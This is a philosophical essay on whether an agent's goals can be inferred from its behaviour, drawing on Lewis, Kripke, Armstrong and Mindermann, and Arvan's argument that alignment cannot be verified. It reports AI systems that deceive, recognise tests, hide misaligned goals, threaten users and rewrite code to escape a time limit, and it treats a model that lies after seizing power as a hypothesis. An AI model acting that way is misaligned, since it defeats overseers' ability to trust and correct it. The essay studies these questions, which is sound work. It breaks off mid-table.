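Hopeful Karl doubts that it will rain but hates getting wet. Gloomy Karl expects rain but minds getting wet only half as much, and he dislikes carrying an umbrella for nothing. Both combinations of belief and desire are ordinary, and both lead him to take the umbrella by the same margin.

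An observer could try to tell whether Karl is hopeful or gloomy by letting him choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. It seems that hopeful Karl should bet on the coin, because he thinks heads is more likely than rain, and that gloomy Karl should bet on rain. If Karl bets on the coin, the observer will probably conclude that he is hopeful.

But this follows only if the prize is worth as much to Karl when it rains as when it doesn't. Suppose it is worth 1 to hopeful Karl in any weather, but to gloomy Karl it is worth 0.5 if it rains and 1.75 if it doesn't. A bet on rain is then worth 0.3 to hopeful Karl and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to gloomy Karl. A bet on the coin is worth 0.5 to hopeful Karl and 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75) = 0.5 to gloomy Karl. So gloomy Karl bets on the coin too.

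These numbers come from a general rule. Let s be a state of the world, such as rain, and let a be an act. Take an agent with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(s, a). Choose any other probabilities p'(s), as long as p'(s) is above zero wherever p(s) is, and define new utilities:

u'(s, a) = u(s, a) × p(s) / p'(s).

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the act's utility in that state. Since p'(s) × u'(s, a) = p(s) × u(s, a) in every state, each act has the same expected utility under both descriptions. An observer therefore cannot tell the descriptions apart from any number of choices between acts. In the example, the utilities for rain are multiplied by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the benefit of 10 becomes 5, and those for a dry day are multiplied by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so the loss of 4 becomes 7.

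Watching how Karl reacts to new information doesn't reveal whether he is hopeful or gloomy. Elliott stresses that for Lewis, an interpretation must fit what Karl would do after receiving any evidence, including evidence he never gets. Someone who fears clowns is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes even if he never sees any. But suppose that Karl sees dark clouds, and that hopeful and gloomy Karl agree that such clouds are four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The probability of rain rises to about 0.63 for hopeful Karl and 0.86 for gloomy Karl. For both, p × benefit is now about 4.3 times (1 − p) × cost, so they still make the same choice. The same holds for any evidence, as long as they agree on how likely it is in each state.

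To tell them apart by their choices, the observer needs a further assumption, usually *state-independent utility*, which means that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever state it occurs in. Suppose that hopeful Karl's utilities satisfy this, and that he can either win or fail to win the prize in every state. The new utilities then satisfy it only if p(s)/p'(s) is the same number in every state. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, that number must be 1, so p' and p are identical. Under this assumption, the observer can infer Karl's probabilities from his bets. The umbrella decision alone would not be enough, because it involves no prize that Karl could win in both kinds of weather.

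The assumption is often false of ordinary goods. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and money may be worth less to a man after the death of the wife he meant to spend it with. The observer can describe the outcomes more carefully, so that Karl values staying dry rather than the umbrella. But then she has to decide which outcomes are equally good for him in different states, and she can't learn this from his choices.

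Elliott thinks that theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage show that an agent's preferences do not determine a unique set of probabilities and utilities, because the theorems usually establish uniqueness only under idealized and unrealistic conditions. Philosophers often draw the opposite conclusion from them.

The observer could ask Karl how likely he thinks rain is. His answer would help, but she would have to interpret it too, and Davidson's emeralds example shows how belief and meaning can be traded against each other. Lewis would also look at Karl's evidence. If Karl has just read a forecast that gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it is more reasonable for him to be hopeful than gloomy. Elliott reports that Lewis, in his later work, expected the causes and effects of Karl's inner states to leave their content badly underdetermined, and relied on further limits on what a person could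 reasonably believe or want.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Hopeful Karl and gloomy Karl both choose perfectly rationally. Real people make mistakes, and an interpreter who allows for this has even more freedom in attributing beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann study this situation by splitting a person's policy into a planner and a reward function. The planner has to capture all of the person's biases, false beliefs and lack of foresight.

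Since any reward function fits any policy if the planner is suitable, Karl's policy has a huge number of splits. Three of them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are especially easy to construct:

- Karl wants nothing. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner produces his actual policy whatever reward function it receives.
- Karl wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he does. His reward function is Shah's, which rewards only the act that his policy prescribes, and his planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
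- Karl hates everything he does. His reward function gives −1 for the act that his policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and his planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

The mirror image of any split comes from reversing its signs. For each planner p, define a negative planner −p, which does with any reward function R what p would do with −R. If we give −p the reward function −R, the two reversals cancel:

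(−p)(−R) = p(R).

If R gives 3 for taking the umbrella and 2.8 for leaving it, someone who perfectly maximizes R will take it. Under −R, taking it scores −3 and leaving it −2.8, so someone who perfectly minimizes −R will also take it. The two act alike in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this from a milder ambiguity, which arises when an observer has seen a perfectly rational agent in too few environments. The observer can resolve the milder ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments, but more observation would not distinguish a split from its mirror image.

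This matters to anyone building a machine to act on a person's behalf. The machine's *regret* is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved, as measured by the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. Because every reward function fits the person's behavior, the machine can't rule that one out by observation.

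### Why simplicity does not pick out the true split

It is natural to reply that the degenerate splits are absurd and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. A preference for simplicity usually does solve problems of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that the degenerate splits are about as simple as any split can be:

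1. If a program produces a planner and a reward function, a short addition makes it produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any split of it.
2. If a program produces the policy, another short addition makes it produce a degenerate split. For example, the addition might be "ignore the reward and follow this policy, and set the reward to zero".
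3. Each degenerate split is therefore, at worst, only slightly more complex than the simplest split.

This holds even though mentioning a goal often makes a description much shorter. A list of a chess program's moves in every position would be astronomically long, whereas "it plays whatever is most likely to win" is brief. The shortest description of the policy can mention winning too, so the degenerate split can pair a planner that plays whatever is most likely to win, regardless of its reward function, with a reward function of zero. This split is just as short, although it attributes no goal to the program.

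One could object that in such a case the goal has only moved into the description of the planner. This seems right for the chess program, and it suggests that the formal division into planner and reward doesn't capture everything we mean by a goal. The objection is less helpful for people if, as Armstrong and Mindermann suspect, the sensible way to split a human policy into planner and reward contains information that isn't in the policy.

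Reversing the signs in a split also adds very little to its length. The observer therefore can't reliably use simplicity to tell whether a person loves what she seems to be pursuing or hates it and is very bad at avoiding it.

These results are limited because "about as simple" means within a certain number of bits that depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could contrive a language in which the true split has the shortest program. They consider only languages in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code. Even in these languages, small differences can matter, because if each additional bit makes a hypothesis half as probable, ten additional bits make it about a thousand times less probable. An observer who prefers simplicity may therefore strongly favor one split, but the theorems give her no reason to expect it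 to be the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible split is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from the sensible split. One of their reasons is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

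They add that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that one person may change her mind about which choices are rational. They infer that choosing a particular split requires information that isn't in the policy. But people might also disagree because there is no single true split, and the person's goals are partly indeterminate.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help, because no function is simpler than zero everywhere. Requiring a simple planner doesn't help either, because "pick the highest immediate reward" is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate splits above. But an observer could still combine two of them, so that Karl wants nothing in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what he does in the other half.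 Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains even if the measure accounts for how long the programs run.

### Normative assumptions

Since neither observation nor simplicity is enough, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add what they call *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as approximately rational behavior, and observation can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this limit to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People evidently make such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so this agreement must come from something people share besides a preference for simplicity.

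Economists have long used a strong assumption of this kind, that people choose what they prefer. Many methods for learning reward functions use a looser one, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Both give definite answers but go wrong when someone makes the same mistake again and again. If a student keeps missing deadlines she could meet, it doesn't follow that she wants to miss them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a minimal set of assumptions that would let an observer learn the rest from data.

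Lewis's principles could serve as assumptions of this kind. Rationalization excludes the Karl who always does what he hates most, and charity excludes the Karl who wants nothing. But Lewis goes further and thinks these principles define belief and desire. If he is right, an interpretation that badly violates them is false, not just one we have decided to ignore. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true" split without explaining what makes it true, and they call a split reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. If only those judgments make a split true, a person's goals are indeterminate wherever the judgments conflict.

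Different assumptions can also lead to different conclusions about whether a person has been manipulated. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement and starts buying a product. On one split, she never wanted it, and the advertisement overrode her normal planning. On another, she is rational throughout, and her reward function has always favored buying the product after seeing the advertisement. Both splits produce the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if a machine built to satisfy her reward function assigns the second split a very low probability, it might do best by overriding her choices, as long as it gives her wants that are easy enough to satisfy.

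In an appendix, they illustrate one way to find out more. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house beats any hand he could have except four tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may think, based on how confidently he has played, that he has the four tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but Alice is rational either way, because the difference in belief makes up for the difference in desire.

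One could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judging her by such tests already requires many normative assumptions. They suggest looking at how she decides. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. This works only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" in the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the quantities in a human brain aren't labeled.

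## How far the two problems resemble the problem of goals

Ruth, Karl and the CoinRun agent each behave in ways that fit more than one description. The arguments about them have the same general form, but they differ in what evidence the observer may use and in their conclusions.

| | Rule-following | Radical interpretation | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every answer Ruth has given, and every fact about her mind and behavior | Quine: what a speaker would agree or disagree with. Lewis: every physical fact about Karl | The agent's play so far, or its complete policy |
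| Rival hypotheses | Addition or quus | "Rabbit" or "rabbit part"; hopeful or gloomy Karl | The coin, the coin until a date, or the right-hand end |
| What seems to be missing | A fact that makes 125 the correct answer | Something that connects the evidence to one set of beliefs, desires and meanings | A limit on what counts as a goal and on how badly an agent may pursue it |
| Conclusion | Nobody ever means anything by a word (Kripke looks for a way out) | Quine: a great deal is indeterminate. Lewis: very little is | Goal attributions are empty, or they rest on assumptions that observation can't supply |

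### Rivals that survive more data

The closest resemblance is between quus and the dated goal. Each changes what the obvious hypothesis requires somewhere beyond the cases seen so far. Suppose that the coin is in a random place on every level and that an agent has fetched it on 100 levels in a row. Let Gₖ be the goal "get the coin on the first k levels, and after that run to the right". The observer can reject G₁ to G₉₉, at least if the agent is competent, but G₁₀₀ and every later goal still fit. If the agent fetches the coin on the next level too, the observer can also reject G₁₀₀, but infinitely many of these goals will still fit.

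Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that testing a language model on unfamiliar data only makes its finite record longer. They also deny that "learning in the limit" answers Kripke. In this branch of learning theory, a learner sees more and more examples and, under suitable conditions, eventually settles on the right rule for good. One reason to agree with them is that the learner may never be able to tell that it has made its last wrong guess.

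Choosing one of the remaining hypotheses therefore requires something from outside the record. Scientists prefer simple hypotheses, Lewis uses his six principles, and Armstrong and Mindermann add normative assumptions.

### What a complete policy would settle

A complete policy would distinguish the dated goal from "get the coin", but no number of choices would distinguish gloomy Karl from hopeful Karl.

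Complete behavior identifies a rule more easily than a goal. Suppose an observer learns what Ruth would answer for every pair of numbers, and every answer is the sum. Addition is the only function that makes all those answers correct. The skeptic can still say that Ruth means quus, but he must also say that she makes a mistake whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more.

A utility function isn't a list of correct acts in this way, and different functions can have the same best policy. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a proof of this by Skalse and Abate. Suppose two agents play a game without chance. One gets a prize for reaching the coin, and the prize shrinks with every second. The other loses a point for every second before it reaches the coin. Both will take the fastest route to the coin on every level. The first agent would rather play than not, and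 the second would rather not play, but the game never offers them that choice. An observer who knows both complete policies and that neither agent makes mistakes still can't tell which agent has which utility function.

The vacuity objection is therefore closer to radical interpretation than to quus. It doesn't depend on the record of behavior being short. Similarly, Quine's two translators can disagree about "rabbit" even when they agree about everything the speaker would say yes to.

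The two problems become more alike once we allow for mistakes. "Ruth means quus and goes wrong from 57 on" and "the agent wants to avoid the right-hand end and is very bad at avoiding it" both combine an unlikely standard with a pattern of failure that hides it.

### Correctness and prediction

As Lawson (2025) describes the problem in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, Kripke's skeptic asks for something rule-like that could justify correct usage. He doesn't ask what Ruth will say next. An engineer usually has a more modest aim. If she could look up what the CoinRun agent would do on every possible level, she would know where it will miss the coin and could decide whether to use it. It wouldn't matter to her whether the agent likes the right-hand end or dislikes everywhere else.

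Nobody has a complete list of what a real system would do in every situation, and this is the main reason for attributing goals to it. An engineer hopes to use the system's goal to predict what it will do in situations she hasn't tried. If two candidate goals lead to the same behavior in every situation, it is harmless that she can't tell which is right, because both give the same predictions. But a goal that changes after a certain date could be disastrous, since it may fit everything she has observed so far. Her problem is mostly the problem of induction, as raised by Hume and Goodman, although people often introduce it with Kripke's example.

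She can't always ignore the difference between goals that lead to the same policy. If she retrains two systems that act alike but have different goals, their policies might change in different ways, which a description of the systems as they are now doesn't cover.

Predicting a person's behavior is also not enough for a machine that is supposed to help that person. Alice, the poker player, may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. A machine could predict every bet she makes and still serve her badly if it didn't know which result she wanted. So the part of the problem that most resembles Kripke's problem applies to human goals at least as much as to the goals of machines.

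### Whether a machine's goal has a standard of error

If Ruth means addition by "plus", 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 no matter what she is inclined to say. It is less clear what would count as a mistake by the CoinRun agent's own standard. When it runs past the coin, it fails to do what its designers wanted. But if its goal is whatever best summarizes its behavior, an observer can treat any surprising move either as a mistake or as a reason to revise the summary. The same question arises for the language model that picked up useless keys.

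*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's performance. A machine can therefore produce the same outputs as someone who adds and still not be following the rule of addition. If goals also require such a practice, a machine trained and tested in isolation has no goals, even if it reliably reaches the coin.

One could instead look for the standard in how a system fails. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule either to extend it to harder cases or to get gradually worse as it runs short of memory or numerical precision. They take a sudden collapse in performance as a sign that the system never had the rule. This test is sensible, but it won't satisfy the skeptic, who can invent a rule that departs from addition gradually. It also presupposes that the observer can tell a limitation from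 a different aim, which is the problem of separating a planner from a reward function. And although we know the right answers in arithmetic independently of the machine, we have no equally independent way to know what an agent's own goal requires of it.

People seem willing to say that a chess program blundered when it gives away its queen for nothing. They might say this because its programmers built it to win, or because it estimates its chance of winning and got the estimate wrong. These two standards usually agree for a chess program, but they may not for the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for coins in training but has not been shown to compute anything about coins when it plays. Whether a machine's goal has a standard of error therefore depends partly on whether that standard can come from what the machine was built or trained to do, from what it computes, or from neither.

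### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes an unusually direct use of the parallel. In a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, whose title describes interpretability and alignment as "fool's errands", he applies Goodman's riddle and Kripke's paradox to large language models. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, restates the argument for readers of Scientific American. It goes roughly as follows:

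1. A language model could meet endlessly many prompts and situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions.
2. To be sure that it is aligned with human values, researchers would need to know how it will behave in all of them.
3. Whatever they do, they collect evidence from only a tiny part of this range. No test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity.
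4. For any aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it equally well.
5. Researchers can therefore never reliably establish that a model is aligned.

In his example of a misaligned function, a model tells the truth until it takes power over humanity at midnight at the start of 2026, and then lies. Until then, it would behave exactly like a model that always tells the truth. No AI system took power over humanity on that date, so the condition was never met, and the model's honesty since then is not evidence against the function. The example also works with a later date.

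The paper goes beyond the fifth step and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers have. This is a much stronger claim, because someone can be unable to exclude a hypothesis without having reason to believe it. The skeptic about Ruth, for example, never claims that she *probably* meant quus.

Arvan's third premise covers interpretability as well as behavioral tests. He argues that what researchers find when they study a network's internal workings also comes from a limited range of cases. He adds that a model that seems aligned may learn a misaligned concept later. This is possible if its training continues. But a network whose weights no longer change computes one fixed function from its input to the probabilities of its outputs. It may contain a harmful response that no test has triggered, but that response is already part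 of the function.

### Why counting functions gives no probability

The conclusion about probability depends on there being many more misaligned functions than aligned ones. With infinitely many prompts, the two sets are the same size in the usual mathematical sense. Most questions have more than one truthful answer, even if the answers differ only in wording, so there are also infinitely many functions that always give truthful answers, and these can be matched one to one with the misaligned functions.

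Real models accept prompts of limited length and have finitely many parameters, each stored with limited precision. A model could therefore compute only a finite, though astronomically large, number of functions. Most of these functions may well be misaligned, but that makes a misaligned function likely only if all the functions are about equally likely.

Giving every function the same weight would make learning from experience impossible. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 possible answers and every way of assigning answers to prompts is equally likely. Then we can't use a model's answers to earlier prompts to predict its answer to a new one. If only one answer to each prompt is correct, a model that has answered a million prompts correctly still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a new one right. The CoinRun agent avoided obstacles on new levels as skillfully as before, so equal weights are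 badly wrong for trained networks. With equal weights, we would expect it to have moved at random whenever it saw an unfamiliar screen.

With other weights, infinitely many rivals can remain while their total probability shrinks toward zero. Let A be the function that always tells the truth, and let Mₖ be the function that tells the truth until day k and lies from then on. Give them these probabilities before any testing:

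P(A) = 1/2, and P(Mₖ) = 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The probabilities of all the Mₖ add up to 1/2. After n days without a lie, the observer can reject M₁ to Mₙ, and the rest have a total weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. So

P(A, given n truthful days) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ⁿ).

After ten days this is 1024/1025, or about 99.9 percent, although infinitely many misaligned functions still fit everything the model has done.

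These weights are as arbitrary as equal ones. An observer could instead give A a probability of 0.01 and give 0.99 to a function that starts lying only when it has real power over people. Both functions predict perfect behavior in every test before then, so no such test would change their probabilities. The disagreement is therefore about which functions training is likely to produce, and counting the functions doesn't settle that.

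*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the objection that Arvan's reasoning would apply equally to gravity. Our experience is consistent with endlessly many theories in which gravity stops at some future date, and with only one in which it is permanent. Yet nobody concludes that gravity will probably fail. The post replies that we can safely expect simple explanations to be right about nature but not about language models, because their learning algorithms can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

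This reply may be correct, but it changes the argument. The doubt now depends on how language models in particular learn, which researchers can investigate, and no longer on infinity. There is evidence on both sides. The CoinRun agent's skill at avoiding obstacles generalized in the simplest way, but its pursuit of the coin generalized in a way nobody wanted. Barman and colleagues cite experiments in which small networks similar to language models tolerated slight changes from their training data, but their performance collapsed as the changes grew. They also examined six published methods of improving this. Many helped, some considerably, but none eliminated the collapse. Holding power over people would be a large change from anything in a model's training or testing, so this kind of evidence supports Arvan's third premise better than counting functions does.

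Arvan has another argument that doesn't rely on counting. He says that language models can deceive and can recognize tests, and that the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals is to hide them. If a misaligned model would pass a test as reliably as an aligned one, then passing is no evidence of alignment. But it is no evidence of misalignment either, so the observer should keep the probability she had before the test. His examples also suggest that concealment is far from perfect. He mentions chatbots that threatened users and a research system that rewrote its code to get around a time limit, and people discovered all of this by observing the systems.

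Arvan's remedy is to treat AI systems as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his proof. The behavior of a person who has obeyed the law for forty years also fits the rule "obey the law until next Tuesday", yet we rely on deterrence because we think we can predict how people will respond to it. If finite evidence can support that prediction about people, then the fact that the evidence also fits rules on which behavior changes at a later date can't show that it never supports such a prediction about machines.

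### The limits of verification

Agarwal defends a narrower impossibility claim. It concerns formal certificates, which guarantee that a system is aligned, and Agarwal allows that testing may still give useful probabilistic assurance. The paper's versions contain different theorems. In the first, dated March 8, 2026, Agarwal argues that no procedure for issuing certificates can have all three of these properties:

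- *soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- *generality*: its certificates cover every possible input, and it never rejects an aligned system;
- *tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

One argument that behavior does not identify a system's internal goals starts from a fact about neural networks. If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, the order of the internal activations changes but every output stays the same. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. Many internally different networks therefore behave identically on all inputs.

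This alone shows nothing about goals, since renumbering a network's neurons hardly gives it a new goal. Agarwal also needs the claim that two networks can give the same output for every input but differ in how well aligned they are. Agarwal supports this claim with four bodies of research, including the CoinRun experiments. But three of the four concern systems that behave alike on their training data and differently in new conditions. Such systems have different policies, and someone who knew the policies could tell them apart. Only the fourth concerns networks that behave identically on all inputs. These networks compute the same outputs by different causal routes, but the research doesn't show that the different routes amount to different goals.

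The first version also seems inconsistent about what alignment depends on. At one point it states that alignment must depend on what a system computes and not on its parameters. The argument about internal goals relies on the opposite assumption, that two systems can compute the same function and differ in alignment. If the first claim is right, a system's complete policy determines whether it is aligned, even if the policy doesn't determine its goal. If the second is right, something other than the policy must make one of the two systems misaligned, and Agarwal doesn't identify it in the proof.

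A later version bases the result on two other barriers, one computational and one statistical, and describes an experiment that bears on Arvan's third premise. Agarwal trained a tiny network, with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A verification program then calculated, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce for a whole region of inputs. It proved that the output was high enough throughout a region covering 49 percent of the required area, but couldn't prove this for the whole area.

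Even the smaller region contains far more inputs than anyone could test, but a proof from the network's weights can cover cases that nobody has tried. Evidence about a network therefore doesn't have to come from sampling its behavior. However, this proof concerns one simple property of a very small network, and "never deceives people" is much harder to define than "at least 0.5".

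## Dispositions as the facts that settle a rule or a goal

A proof about inputs that nobody has tried shows what a network *would* do. Ruth's disposition to answer 125 is likewise a fact about what she would do, and a glass's fragility is a fact about what it would do if struck. A glass that sits in a cupboard for a century is still fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object's actual behavior never seems to be necessary for it to have a disposition.

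On the simplest dispositional theory, Ruth means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The theory is meant to explain meaning in terms of something more basic, so it can't use the notion of meaning to describe the dispositions without being circular.

### Kripke's three objections

Kripke's first objection is that Ruth's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them to her, so she isn't disposed to give their sum, or any other answer. The skeptic can redefine quus so that it equals the sum for all numbers Ruth can handle and 5 for anything larger. Her dispositions fit this new function as well as they fit addition.

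People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Most of us would say Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a different function, adding without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. On this view, nobody could make a mistake they were disposed to make.

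Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what Ruth would say, whereas meaning concerns what she should say. Suppose she is so tired that she would answer 115. If she wants to use "plus" as she has always meant it, she should still say 125, and a fact about what she would say doesn't seem to explain why.

### Machines that break down

Kripke also considers an appeal to machines. Ruth might build a machine that adds, or claim to be one, and say that she means whatever function the machine computes. If she is talking about the machine's program, the skeptic can reinterpret the program's symbols as he reinterpreted "count". If she is talking about the physical machine, it can only handle numbers up to a certain length, and it can break down.

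To call this a breakdown, we have to know what the machine was supposed to do. Kripke argues that this depends on the program its designer intended, and that the physical machine alone doesn't settle it. If an eccentric designer had wanted the gears to slip at exactly that moment, the machine would be working correctly.

This answer is reasonable for pocket calculators, but Ruth has no designer. The CoinRun agent does have designers, but people who worry about misaligned AI want to know whether a system has a goal that its designers didn't intend. If the designers' intentions settled a system's goal, every system would have the intended goal by definition, and the only question would be how well it pursued that goal.

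### Idealized conditions

On one reply to Kripke, what someone means depends on what they would say in ideal conditions. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes this reply and cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor among its defenders. It draws on cases like salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in water that already holds as much salt as it can. On this view, Ruth is likewise disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, even if their length or her own carelessness sometimes prevents her.

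Simon Blackburn makes a similar point about glass. No ordinary glass will ever reach Alpha Centauri, but we can still say that it would break if someone struck it there. Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass at Alpha Centauri without changing its physical nature. Ruth, however, might need a brain the size of the universe to add the very largest numbers. With such a brain, she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she therefore has the potential to become world champion.

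Ruth's ideal conditions are hard to describe without mentioning what she means. We can imagine her with unlimited time and memory, but we also have to remove her mistakes, and which answers are mistakes depends on whether she means addition or quus. A defender of the dispositional view could reply that physicists use a law about ideal gases although no real gas is ideal. But physicists can describe an ideal gas without mentioning the law, for example by saying that its particles take up no room and don't attract each other.

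### Building long sums from single steps

In 2020, the philosopher Jared Warren proposed a dispositional theory that doesn't require an enormous brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it with column addition. Ruth may not be able to say at once what 1,091 + 2,906 is, but she can work out 3,997 column by column. If the numbers were long enough, she would die before reaching the last column, but she is still disposed to handle each column in a particular way. If the digits are 3 and 8 and she has carried 1, she will write 2 and carry 1. Warren says these linked dispositions give her a *composite* disposition to produce the sum, even though she could never complete the calculation.

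The skeptic might ask why the steps should combine in this way. Perhaps Ruth's composite disposition is to add column by column and then, if the calculation has taken more than a lifetime, to cross everything out and write 5. Warren can answer that Ruth has no disposition to take that extra step. That seems a good answer, and Guardo also finds Warren's treatment of large numbers promising.

Warren deals with mistakes by counting only Ruth's dispositions to give stable answers in normal conditions. Conditions are normal when nothing inside or outside her, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. An answer is stable if she tends to get it again when she checks. She means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, her stable answer is the sum. This handles occasional slips, but Smith is a harder case. If he forgets to carry when he is sober and rested,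 and forgets again when he checks, Warren has to say that Smith's "plus" requires 28, unless whatever makes him forget counts as interference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ruth could be in normal conditions, mean some quus-like function and be wrong every time she gives the sum. To rule this out, Warren would apparently have to include "Ruth means addition" among the normal conditions, which would make his theory circular. But Warren could say the case is impossible, because on his theory meaning addition is just having the right dispositions.

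Guardo's own objection is harder to answer. Ruth may be disposed to say 125 when she is sober and 5 when she is on LSD. She has both dispositions now, even if she never takes the drug. Why should only the first determine what she means? Warren may have shown that she means addition if her sober, stable answers set the standard, but he still has to explain why they do.

This is a normal thing to ask of a theory. Neuroscientists who say that the neocortex stores general knowledge, such as the fact that elephants have trunks, can support their claim with evidence from brain injuries and brain scans. According to Guardo, dispositional theories have no comparable explanation of what makes their chosen dispositions special. He considers and rejects three replies: that these dispositions yield the right answers, that they operate in ideal conditions, and that they operate in standard ones.

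### Ginsborg's sense of appropriateness

Ginsborg thinks idealization can deal with large numbers and mistakes, but not with the difference between "would" and "should". When salt fails to dissolve, we don't say it did something it shouldn't have. So she adds something to the dispositional theory.

Ginsborg imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. When the child says "40" and then "42", someone asks whether she should have said "43" instead. The child is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. She may not be able to explain why, and she may never have thought of herself as adding 2. Ginsborg calls the child's attitude a claim to *primitive normativity*, meaning that the child takes 42 to be appropriate after the earlier numbers without relying on any rule that she already grasps.

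A parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees green things has a disposition too, but Ginsborg thinks it has no such sense of appropriateness. Its training and nature explain what it says. The child's training and nature also explain why she says "42", and her sense of appropriateness doesn't cause her to say it. She goes on in the way that comes naturally to her, but also takes this to be the right way. On Ginsborg's account, Ruth means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum and takes each answer to be appropriate, given how she has used "plus" before.

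This is a better description of how children learn than a theory that requires them to grasp a rule before they can practice it, but it is less clear that it answers the skeptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a pattern of answers that Ruth finds appropriate can still fit more than one function. Smith presumably finds 28 appropriate. Alexander Miller's *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) also argues that Ginsborg's response to the problem of large numbers is inadequate, and that she is wrong to deny that understanding a word guides a speaker in using it.

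If Ginsborg is right, a machine could have all of Ruth's dispositions and still not mean addition, because it might be like the parrot. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right would then not by itself give it a standard it could fail to meet.

### The dispositions of a trained network

A network's dispositions are easier to test than a person's. If we ask Ruth a question, she may remember it, learn from it or get bored, so her dispositions may have changed by the time we ask again. Engineers can make a thousand copies of a trained network and give each a different situation, including situations that will never occur outside the test. As long as the weights don't change, every copy starts with the same dispositions. Engineers can use such tests to decide whether the network's goal is "get the coin" or "go right".

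Kripke's first objection is also weaker here. A game screen has a fixed number of pixels, so there are finitely many possible screens, and the network has an output for each of them. Some numbers are too large for Ruth, but no screen is too large for the network. There are far too many screens to test, but that only makes it hard to learn the agent's dispositions. Barman and colleagues object to dispositional theories by asking how anyone could know that they had a disposition to add rather than to quadd. This is a good question about evidence, but it doesn't show that there is no such disposition.

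The objection about mistakes still applies. An agent's dispositions together make up its policy, which is compatible with more than one utility function and doesn't show which of the agent's acts are errors. An agent that never collects coins on high ledges may want them but be bad at jumping, or it may want only the coins on the ground.

Guardo's objection also applies to language models. A model may refuse a request under one prompt and comply under another, and both dispositions belong to the same weights. Someone who says that one of them shows the model's real goal has to say why. Warren's normal conditions would help only if we knew what counts as normal functioning for a network. Guardo reports that Warren explains a thing's function by its history, so the standard for a network would probably come from its training.

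### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues trained six small language models on 50,000 addition examples each, with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Plain text: trained lengths | Plain text: 1–2 digits longer | Plain text: 3–4 digits longer | Added number structure: 1–2 digits longer | Added number structure: 3–4 digits longer |
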